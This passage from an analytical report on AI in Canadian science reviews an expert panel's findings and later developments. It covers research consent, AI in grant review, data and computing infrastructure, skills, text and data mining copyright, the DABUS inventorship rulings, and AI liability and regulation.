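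Facebook's frequent changes to its feed do not show that users had agreed to be research subjects, though the defenders had a reasonable point about risk. The experiment is also a slightly odd example of the wider problem, because Facebook could have asked its users for consent. Asking is often impractical, because researchers may combine data from several sources years after people provided them. AI may then reveal things that nobody could have foreseen, and consent given at the outset cannot cover unforeseen uses.

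Canada's research ethics policy exempts some studies that use only public information, if people have no reasonable expectation of privacy. The panel doubted that such data are always harmless, particularly when combined. It described an alternative called dynamic consent, in which participants stay in contact with researchers and say which new uses they will allow. This could work well for a study with a list of volunteers, but would be much harder for one that uses millions of social media posts by people the researchers have never contacted.

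Consent also does little for people outside the dataset. A model built on properly collected data can still harm a community, but most ethics boards consider only the risks to participants. Researchers at Stanford University therefore set up an Ethics and Society Review Board for AI projects. Applicants must describe the risks to society, marginalised groups and the wider world, and explain how they will reduce them. Reviewers from several disciplines then work with the applicants to find further risks and remedies.

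Researchers must complete this review before they can access funding, so it takes place while they can still change their plans. Few seem to discuss such risks unprompted. The panel cited an analysis that found only 2% of the 100 most highly cited AI papers discussed potential harms.

### AI in funding decisions and peer review

The panel also considered using AI to judge research, for example by predicting which work will have the most impact. Weis and Jacobson (2021) suggested that funders could use their prediction program to design funding strategies. The panel worried that such predictions could become self-fulfilling. If a funder puts more money into a field because a program rates it highly, more researchers will enter the field and publish in it, and its recorded impact will rise.

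The program may then learn from those figures and rate the field even higher. Fields with low ratings get little chance to prove the prediction wrong, so a poor program could look accurate for years. Early-career researchers may also be at a disadvantage because they have little past work to assess. A funder could test the predictions by awarding some grants without regard to them, much as Jia and colleagues used random reactions to reveal the bias in chemists' choices.

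Access to AI could influence who wins grants. The panel gave the example of a robotic arm that can do as many toxicology tests in a day as a person could do in a year. An application from a laboratory with such a robot will probably look stronger, even if another applicant has better ideas. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described how past funding success leads to more funding, which he called the Matthew effect. AI could reinforce this effect, because a grant can pay for tools that help win the next grant.

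The panel suggested that if AI became the standard for accuracy, funders might consider applicants who don't use it irresponsible and reject them. This is speculative, and the panel gave no example of a funder doing this.

Publishers and funders were already using software to screen for plagiarism, check formatting and assign reviewers. The panel accepted that AI could help with such tasks but was more doubtful about tasks that require judgement. Whether a conflict of interest exists, for instance, can depend on the size of a field and how two scientists know each other. AI trained on past decisions may also repeat the preferences behind them, and applicants might find its reasons as obscure as those of human reviewers.

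The three granting agencies, together with the Canada Foundation for Innovation (CFI), have since issued rules on generative AI, which produces text and other content. They appointed an expert panel to advise them in November 2023. Its members included Richard Isnor, who had also served on the CCA panel, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory. The agencies released their final guidance on 13 November 2024 (UBC SPARC, *Tri-Agency Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The agencies at first required applicants to state whether they had used generative AI but later dropped this requirement.

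Under CIHR, NSERC, SSHRC and CFI's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence in the development and review*, applicants may use generative AI but remain accountable for everything they submit. The same funders' *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that applicants need not disclose this use. Reviewers face much stricter rules and may not upload an application, even to translate it, or their own draft reviews to a generative AI tool. The ban includes tools that their universities have bought and installed.

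Australia is somewhat more permissive. Its National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) says reviewers may use AI to improve the wording of their comments but must rely on their own expertise to score applications.

The Canadian ban is based on confidentiality, so it does not settle whether AI would judge research well. The agencies would have to answer that question if they had a secure system of their own. The guidance also covers only generative AI, and its restrictions apply to reviewers. It does not address an agency's use of other software to assign reviewers or predict impact, both of which concerned the panel.

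The panel had asked who would be responsible if AI fabricated or plagiarised material. For grant applications, the agencies hold the named applicant responsible. They do so under their existing framework for research conduct, which the panel had said they would need to update because of AI. This seems workable for an application, where one person signs for the contents, but it does not resolve what counts as misconduct when AI carries out the research itself.

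Dropping the disclosure rule also leaves the agencies without an obvious way to find out whether applicants who use AI win more grants.

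## Data, computing, skills and law in Canada

To use AI well, a researcher needs suitable data, enough computing power, the right skills and some confidence about what the law allows. The panel thought these were likely to be unevenly distributed across Canada because the country's AI research had developed in only a few places.

### From a few hubs to the whole country

Canada backed AI early. CIFAR funded long-term research programmes from the 1980s, when most computer scientists regarded neural networks as a fringe subject. The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy of 2017 centred on three non-profit institutes: Amii in Alberta, Mila in Quebec and the Vector Institute in Ontario. They host research chairs and connect universities with companies, including foreign multinationals.

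The Council of Canadian Academies report calls this "vertical" growth, and the panel wanted AI to spread to other regions, disciplines and industries. It cited studies showing that concentrating research money brings smaller returns beyond a certain point, but these studies covered research funding in general and cannot show how many AI centres Canada should have. The panel's better argument was that AI is portable. A materials scientist in Saskatoon does not need an AI institute nearby if they can get data, computing time and advice from one elsewhere.

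Prime Minister Mark Carney released an updated national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. It contains $2.3 billion in spending (Riehl, 2026, *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*). The government emphasises education for all Canadians and the use of AI by businesses, but gives few timelines (Baxter, 2026, *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*). This is a kind of horizontal growth, since it should reach people far from the three institutes. The panel was more concerned with scientists in other fields, for whom the most important federal commitment is probably a planned public supercomputer.

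### Research data

In 2021, Canadian research data was stored in repositories that mostly operated independently and followed the customs of their main users. Many relied on competitive grants, so a repository could run out of money while scientists still needed it. Australia had brought its separate data organisations together in 2018. When the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a national body that coordinates research computing and data, asked Canadian researchers about their needs, the top need was data repositories.

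The granting agencies' 2021 policy on research data would require researchers to deposit the data and code behind their publications in a repository, but would not require them to make either public. The agencies set no firm date for the deposit rule and left researchers some freedom to decide which data were relevant. Depositing data protects them from loss but does little to help outsiders train models on them.

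The federal government had the more ambitious goal of making science data open access by 2025, in line with the FAIR principles, which require data to be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable alongside data from other systems) and reusable. The panel described the goal as covering all federally funded science, but added in a footnote that the government had given no details or timeline for extending its open science policies beyond its own research. Even for that research, outsiders can't confirm that the goal has been met without a list of all the data that departments hold.

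Some communities have good reasons not to want their data made open. An Indigenous group within the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation, developed the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). The CARE principles respond to a concern that FAIR overlooks history and differences in power. First Nations in Canada also have their own research standard, OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession).

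FAIR and CARE can work together, because data can be FAIR without being public. A repository could publish a description of a health survey while the community decides who may use the records. CARE conflicts with policies that make data open by default, because a community's authority to control its data includes the right to refuse access. AI increases the risks of both sharing data and withholding it. A community can withdraw a file but cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from it. A model trained without a community's data may work poorly for that community, and small samples already distort the statistics on many Indigenous populations.

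### Computing

The panel did not give computing its own section, and its two remarks on the price of computing appear to conflict. In the second chapter, it listed "inexpensive computing resources" among the reasons for AI's growth in science. In the fifth, it warned that the "high cost of computational resources" helped to concentrate AI in private companies.

Both can be true, because the total cost depends on the price of each calculation and the number a project needs. A biologist who runs an existing image classifier on a few thousand photographs pays very little. A team that trains a leading model from scratch needs so many more calculations that its costs can be enormous even when each one is cheap. In 2021, computing was therefore inexpensive for many users of AI but expensive for those building the largest systems. The panel did not draw this distinction, which would have helped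 funders decide who needed support. Using AI can now be expensive too, as OpenAI's researchers have found with their agents.

The panel also found almost no information on how many Canadian researchers lacked access to AI. It instead reported that 48% of people outside large population centres had high-speed internet access, compared with 76% of people within them. These figures are a poor substitute, since a laboratory may have a fast connection in a town where most homes do not.

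In its 2024 budget, the federal government committed $2 billion over five years to AI computing, according to an entry in the OECD's policy database, *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026). The Digital Research Alliance of Canada says that up to $700 million of this is to encourage private investment and $1 billion is for public supercomputing. That leaves about $300 million for a fund to help smaller companies pay for computing.

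The public supercomputing capacity is for researchers, government and industry, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*. But scientists cannot use the main machine yet, because the government invited applications to build it only on 15 April 2026 (*Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, Government of Canada, 2026). The winner will receive $890 million in public funding (*Canada needs a builder for one of the world's most powerful supercomputers*, Hemmadi, 2026). Until the machine is running, researchers must rely on existing shared systems, commercial services or industrial partners.

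The machine's effect will then depend largely on who gets time on it. If the operators favour groups with a strong record in AI, the three institutes will benefit most, and the machine will deepen the concentration that worried the panel. Reserving some time for first-time users from other disciplines would be a simple way to avoid this.

In August 2026, industry and academic leaders were still calling for more supercomputing power and a national clean electricity grid to supply it (Lowey, 2026, *Sustainable, sovereign AI requires a national clean electricity grid*). The panel had found little agreement on how much AI pollutes. Strubell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that developing certain language models could emit up to 284 tonnes of carbon, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Patterson and colleagues replied that this was 18.7 times too high, which would make the true figure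 about 15 tonnes. Neither estimate is much use for today's far larger models. The panel's point about location remains more useful: about 67% of Canada's electricity came from renewable sources in 2018, but the share varied widely among provinces.

### Skills and jobs

Canada came fifth in an OECD comparison of AI skills for 2015 to 2020, behind India, the United States, China and Germany. The ranking measures national skills, so it is weak evidence that Canadian biologists or engineers can use AI well. Canadian courses also focused heavily on robotics and automation.

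The panel reported disagreement over how to train scientists. Some favour broader doctorates, in which a biologist would also study machine learning, while others would broaden undergraduate degrees and keep doctorates specialised. Language models have since made the programming easier, but a biologist still needs to know enough to spot a flawed model, such as a classifier that recognises horses by a watermark on the photos.

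The panel also wanted students to learn ethics alongside technical skills. The University of Toronto was planning to put ethics modules in its regular computer science courses, following a programme at Harvard. This seems sensible, since students would consider the consequences of a system while learning to design one, but the panel offered no evidence that it changes what graduates do at work.

The panel pointed to two organisations for practical training. Mitacs, a national non-profit, places graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with smaller companies that want to start AI projects. Scale AI subsidises courses for people who already work full-time. The panel included Scale AI's chief executive and gave no enrolment figures or results for either organisation, so its description is evidence only that the training existed.

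Women held about 24% of AI and data science jobs in Canada in 2018, slightly above the global figure of 22%. Among inventors on AI patents, Canada had one woman for every six men, compared with one for every three worldwide. The panel saw this as a loss to science as well as an injustice, citing research that found scientists from under-represented groups tend to produce more novel work.

The panel expected AI to change research jobs more often than eliminate them. It relied partly on work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who had found that most occupations combine tasks that suit machine learning with tasks that do not. The economist Michael Webb had listed chemical engineers, materials engineers and physicists among the occupations most exposed to AI. But exposure means only that AI might take over some of a job's tasks, and employers could respond by cutting jobs or giving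 staff other work.

Later evidence only partly supports the panel. The work of the graduate students who fix the A-Lab's robots at night has changed but not decreased. But in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found from American payroll records that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, with no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. If research follows this pattern, established scientists' jobs will change, as the panel expected, but new graduates will struggle to find work.

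The panel noted that France, Germany, Czechia and Poland had national institutions monitoring AI's effects on employment. Canada could use one too, since critics found job impacts among the gaps in its new AI strategy, according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*.

### Whether text and data mining needs permission

Text and data mining means using software to analyse a large body of material, such as thousands of journal articles that mention a type of alloy. Copyright does not protect the facts in those articles, but the software usually has to copy the articles before it can extract the facts, and copying may require permission. A university's subscription may let its researchers read an article without letting them mine it.

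Canadian law had no specific exception for text and data mining in 2021. A researcher without permission had to rely on fair dealing, which requires a purpose that the Copyright Act allows, such as research, and a use that is fair. In *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada*, a 2004 case about photocopies from a law library, the Supreme Court set out six factors for judging fairness, including the amount copied, the available alternatives and the effect on the original work. The court also accepted that for-profit research can be fair dealing.

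An academic who mines articles has a reasonable case for fair dealing. The copies usually stay private, and the extracted data, such as a table of melting points, does not compete with the original papers. But the software copies whole works, often in large numbers, and a publisher that sells mining licences can argue that it has lost a sale. Fair dealing may also be little help to someone who has signed a licence that forbids mining. A company whose model produces text that competes with the originals has a weaker case.

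Other places have given researchers more certainty. The United Kingdom allows text and data mining for non-commercial research. The panel wrote that the European Union restricts its exception to certain users, such as research organisations, but the EU's 2019 directive also contains a second exception, which lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out.

A House of Commons committee recommended a copyright exception for "informational analysis" in 2019, and the government held a consultation in 2021. Supporters argue an exception would help smaller organisations, which cannot afford to license everything. Opponents say authors would go unpaid, even when the data in their work was expensive to produce. Limiting the exception to non-commercial research would partly address that objection, but many Canadian AI projects are partnerships between universities and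 companies, and it would be unclear whether they qualified.

The government had not settled the copyright question by June 2026. Its 50-page AI strategy does not mention copyright, although the minister responsible for AI had promised the previous summer to address the subject, according to Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'*. Researchers therefore still had to judge each project by the general test of fairness.

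### Whether an AI can be an inventor

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built an AI system called DABUS and applied for patents in many countries on two of its outputs, a food and drink container and a signalling light. He named DABUS as the inventor but claimed the patent rights for himself, arguing that the owner of a machine owns what it produces, as the owner of a fruit tree owns the fruit.

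The panel reported that several patent offices had refused these applications but that South Africa and Australia had granted them. Australia had not granted a patent; in July 2021 an Australian judge ruled that an AI could be an inventor and set aside the patent office's refusal, but this only revived the application. Five judges of the Federal Court of Australia overturned that ruling in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* on 13 April 2022, almost four weeks before the panel's report came out. Australia's highest court later ended the application, according to Managing IP's *Australia's top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling*.

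The text may have been final by April, but the mistake matters because the Australian judgment was the only court ruling in DABUS's favour that the panel cited. The case is also poor evidence that DABUS can invent unaided, because the two sides had agreed that the invention was its output and that Thaler was not the inventor. The judges had to decide only what "inventor" meant in law.

Canada reached its own decision on 5 June 2025, in the Canadian Patent Office's *Thaler, Stephen L. (Re)* (2025). Under the Patent Act, only an inventor or the inventor's legal representative can apply for a patent, but the Act does not define "inventor". The Patent Appeal Board therefore considered the word's ordinary meaning and context. Dictionaries generally describe an inventor as a person. Thaler's lawyers argued that meanings change, as when "computer" meant a person who did calculations. The Board found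 no evidence that the meaning of "inventor" had changed in the same way.

Thaler also could not apply as a legal representative, because without a valid inventor there was nobody whose rights he could take over. The Commissioner of Patents followed the Board's recommendation and refused the application.

The decision rests on the wording of the current law, which Parliament could change. The panel set out policy arguments on both sides. A patent rewards an inventor for disclosing an invention, and although a machine needs no reward, the people who build and run it might. If they cannot get patents, they may keep their discoveries secret, along with their failed experiments, which others might then repeat. On the other hand, a company could use AI to produce masses of patents that block its competitors.

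Few laboratories face Thaler's difficulty, which arose because he insisted that no human was the inventor. A person can still patent an invention made with the help of AI, although it is unclear how much the person must contribute. The rule therefore gives applicants a reason to exaggerate the human role. Who owns patents may matter more to Canada's economy. By 2020, foreign companies had acquired most of the AI patents that Canadian researchers and institutions had filed in the United States since 2015.

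Thaler appealed to the Federal Court on 5 December 2025, according to Lenczner Slaght's *DABUS Down, Not Done* (2025). In June 2026, his law firm, Deeth Williams Wall, described the appeal as ongoing. The firm is also acting in a separate case in the same court about whether an AI can be an author under the Copyright Act.

### Liability and regulation

The panel doubted that existing liability law was adequate for AI. Many people contribute to an AI system, and if its workings are opaque, an injured person may be unable to prove who or what caused the harm. The panel considered new legislation inevitable. In the meantime, research partners can divide responsibility among themselves by contract, but these contracts do not help outsiders injured by the system.

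Older legal principles can still resolve simple cases. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the airline's website chatbot gave them wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It would be much harder to assign blame if a bridge component designed by AI failed ten years later.

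The main federal rules on AI in 2021 were in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers systems that federal departments use to make or support decisions about people. It does not apply to provincial governments, and it affects companies only through what they supply to the federal government. The panel hoped that reforms to privacy law would become the core of broader rules. One of these reforms, Bill C-11, lapsed when the government called the 2021 election, though Quebec passed its own law covering automated decisions that use personal information.

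The federal government tried again in June 2022, a month after the panel's report, with Bill C-27. It combined new privacy rules with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. It died in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued.

The government prioritized stronger data protection in its 2026 strategy, according to Campbell (2026), in *Canada Prime Minister Mark Carney announces questionable national AI strategy*. But Riehl found few details about new privacy rules, and Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, found few about safety. When the strategy came out, Canada still had no general AI law. It relied on the federal directive, provincial legislation, and older laws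 on matters such as privacy and human rights.

The failure of the two bills made little difference to most of the research the panel examined. Data on alloys or proteins are not personal, and the proposed Canadian AI act targeted commercial systems. European law may affect some Canadian laboratories sooner. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but a system loses that exemption if a Canadian company turns it into a product for the European market.
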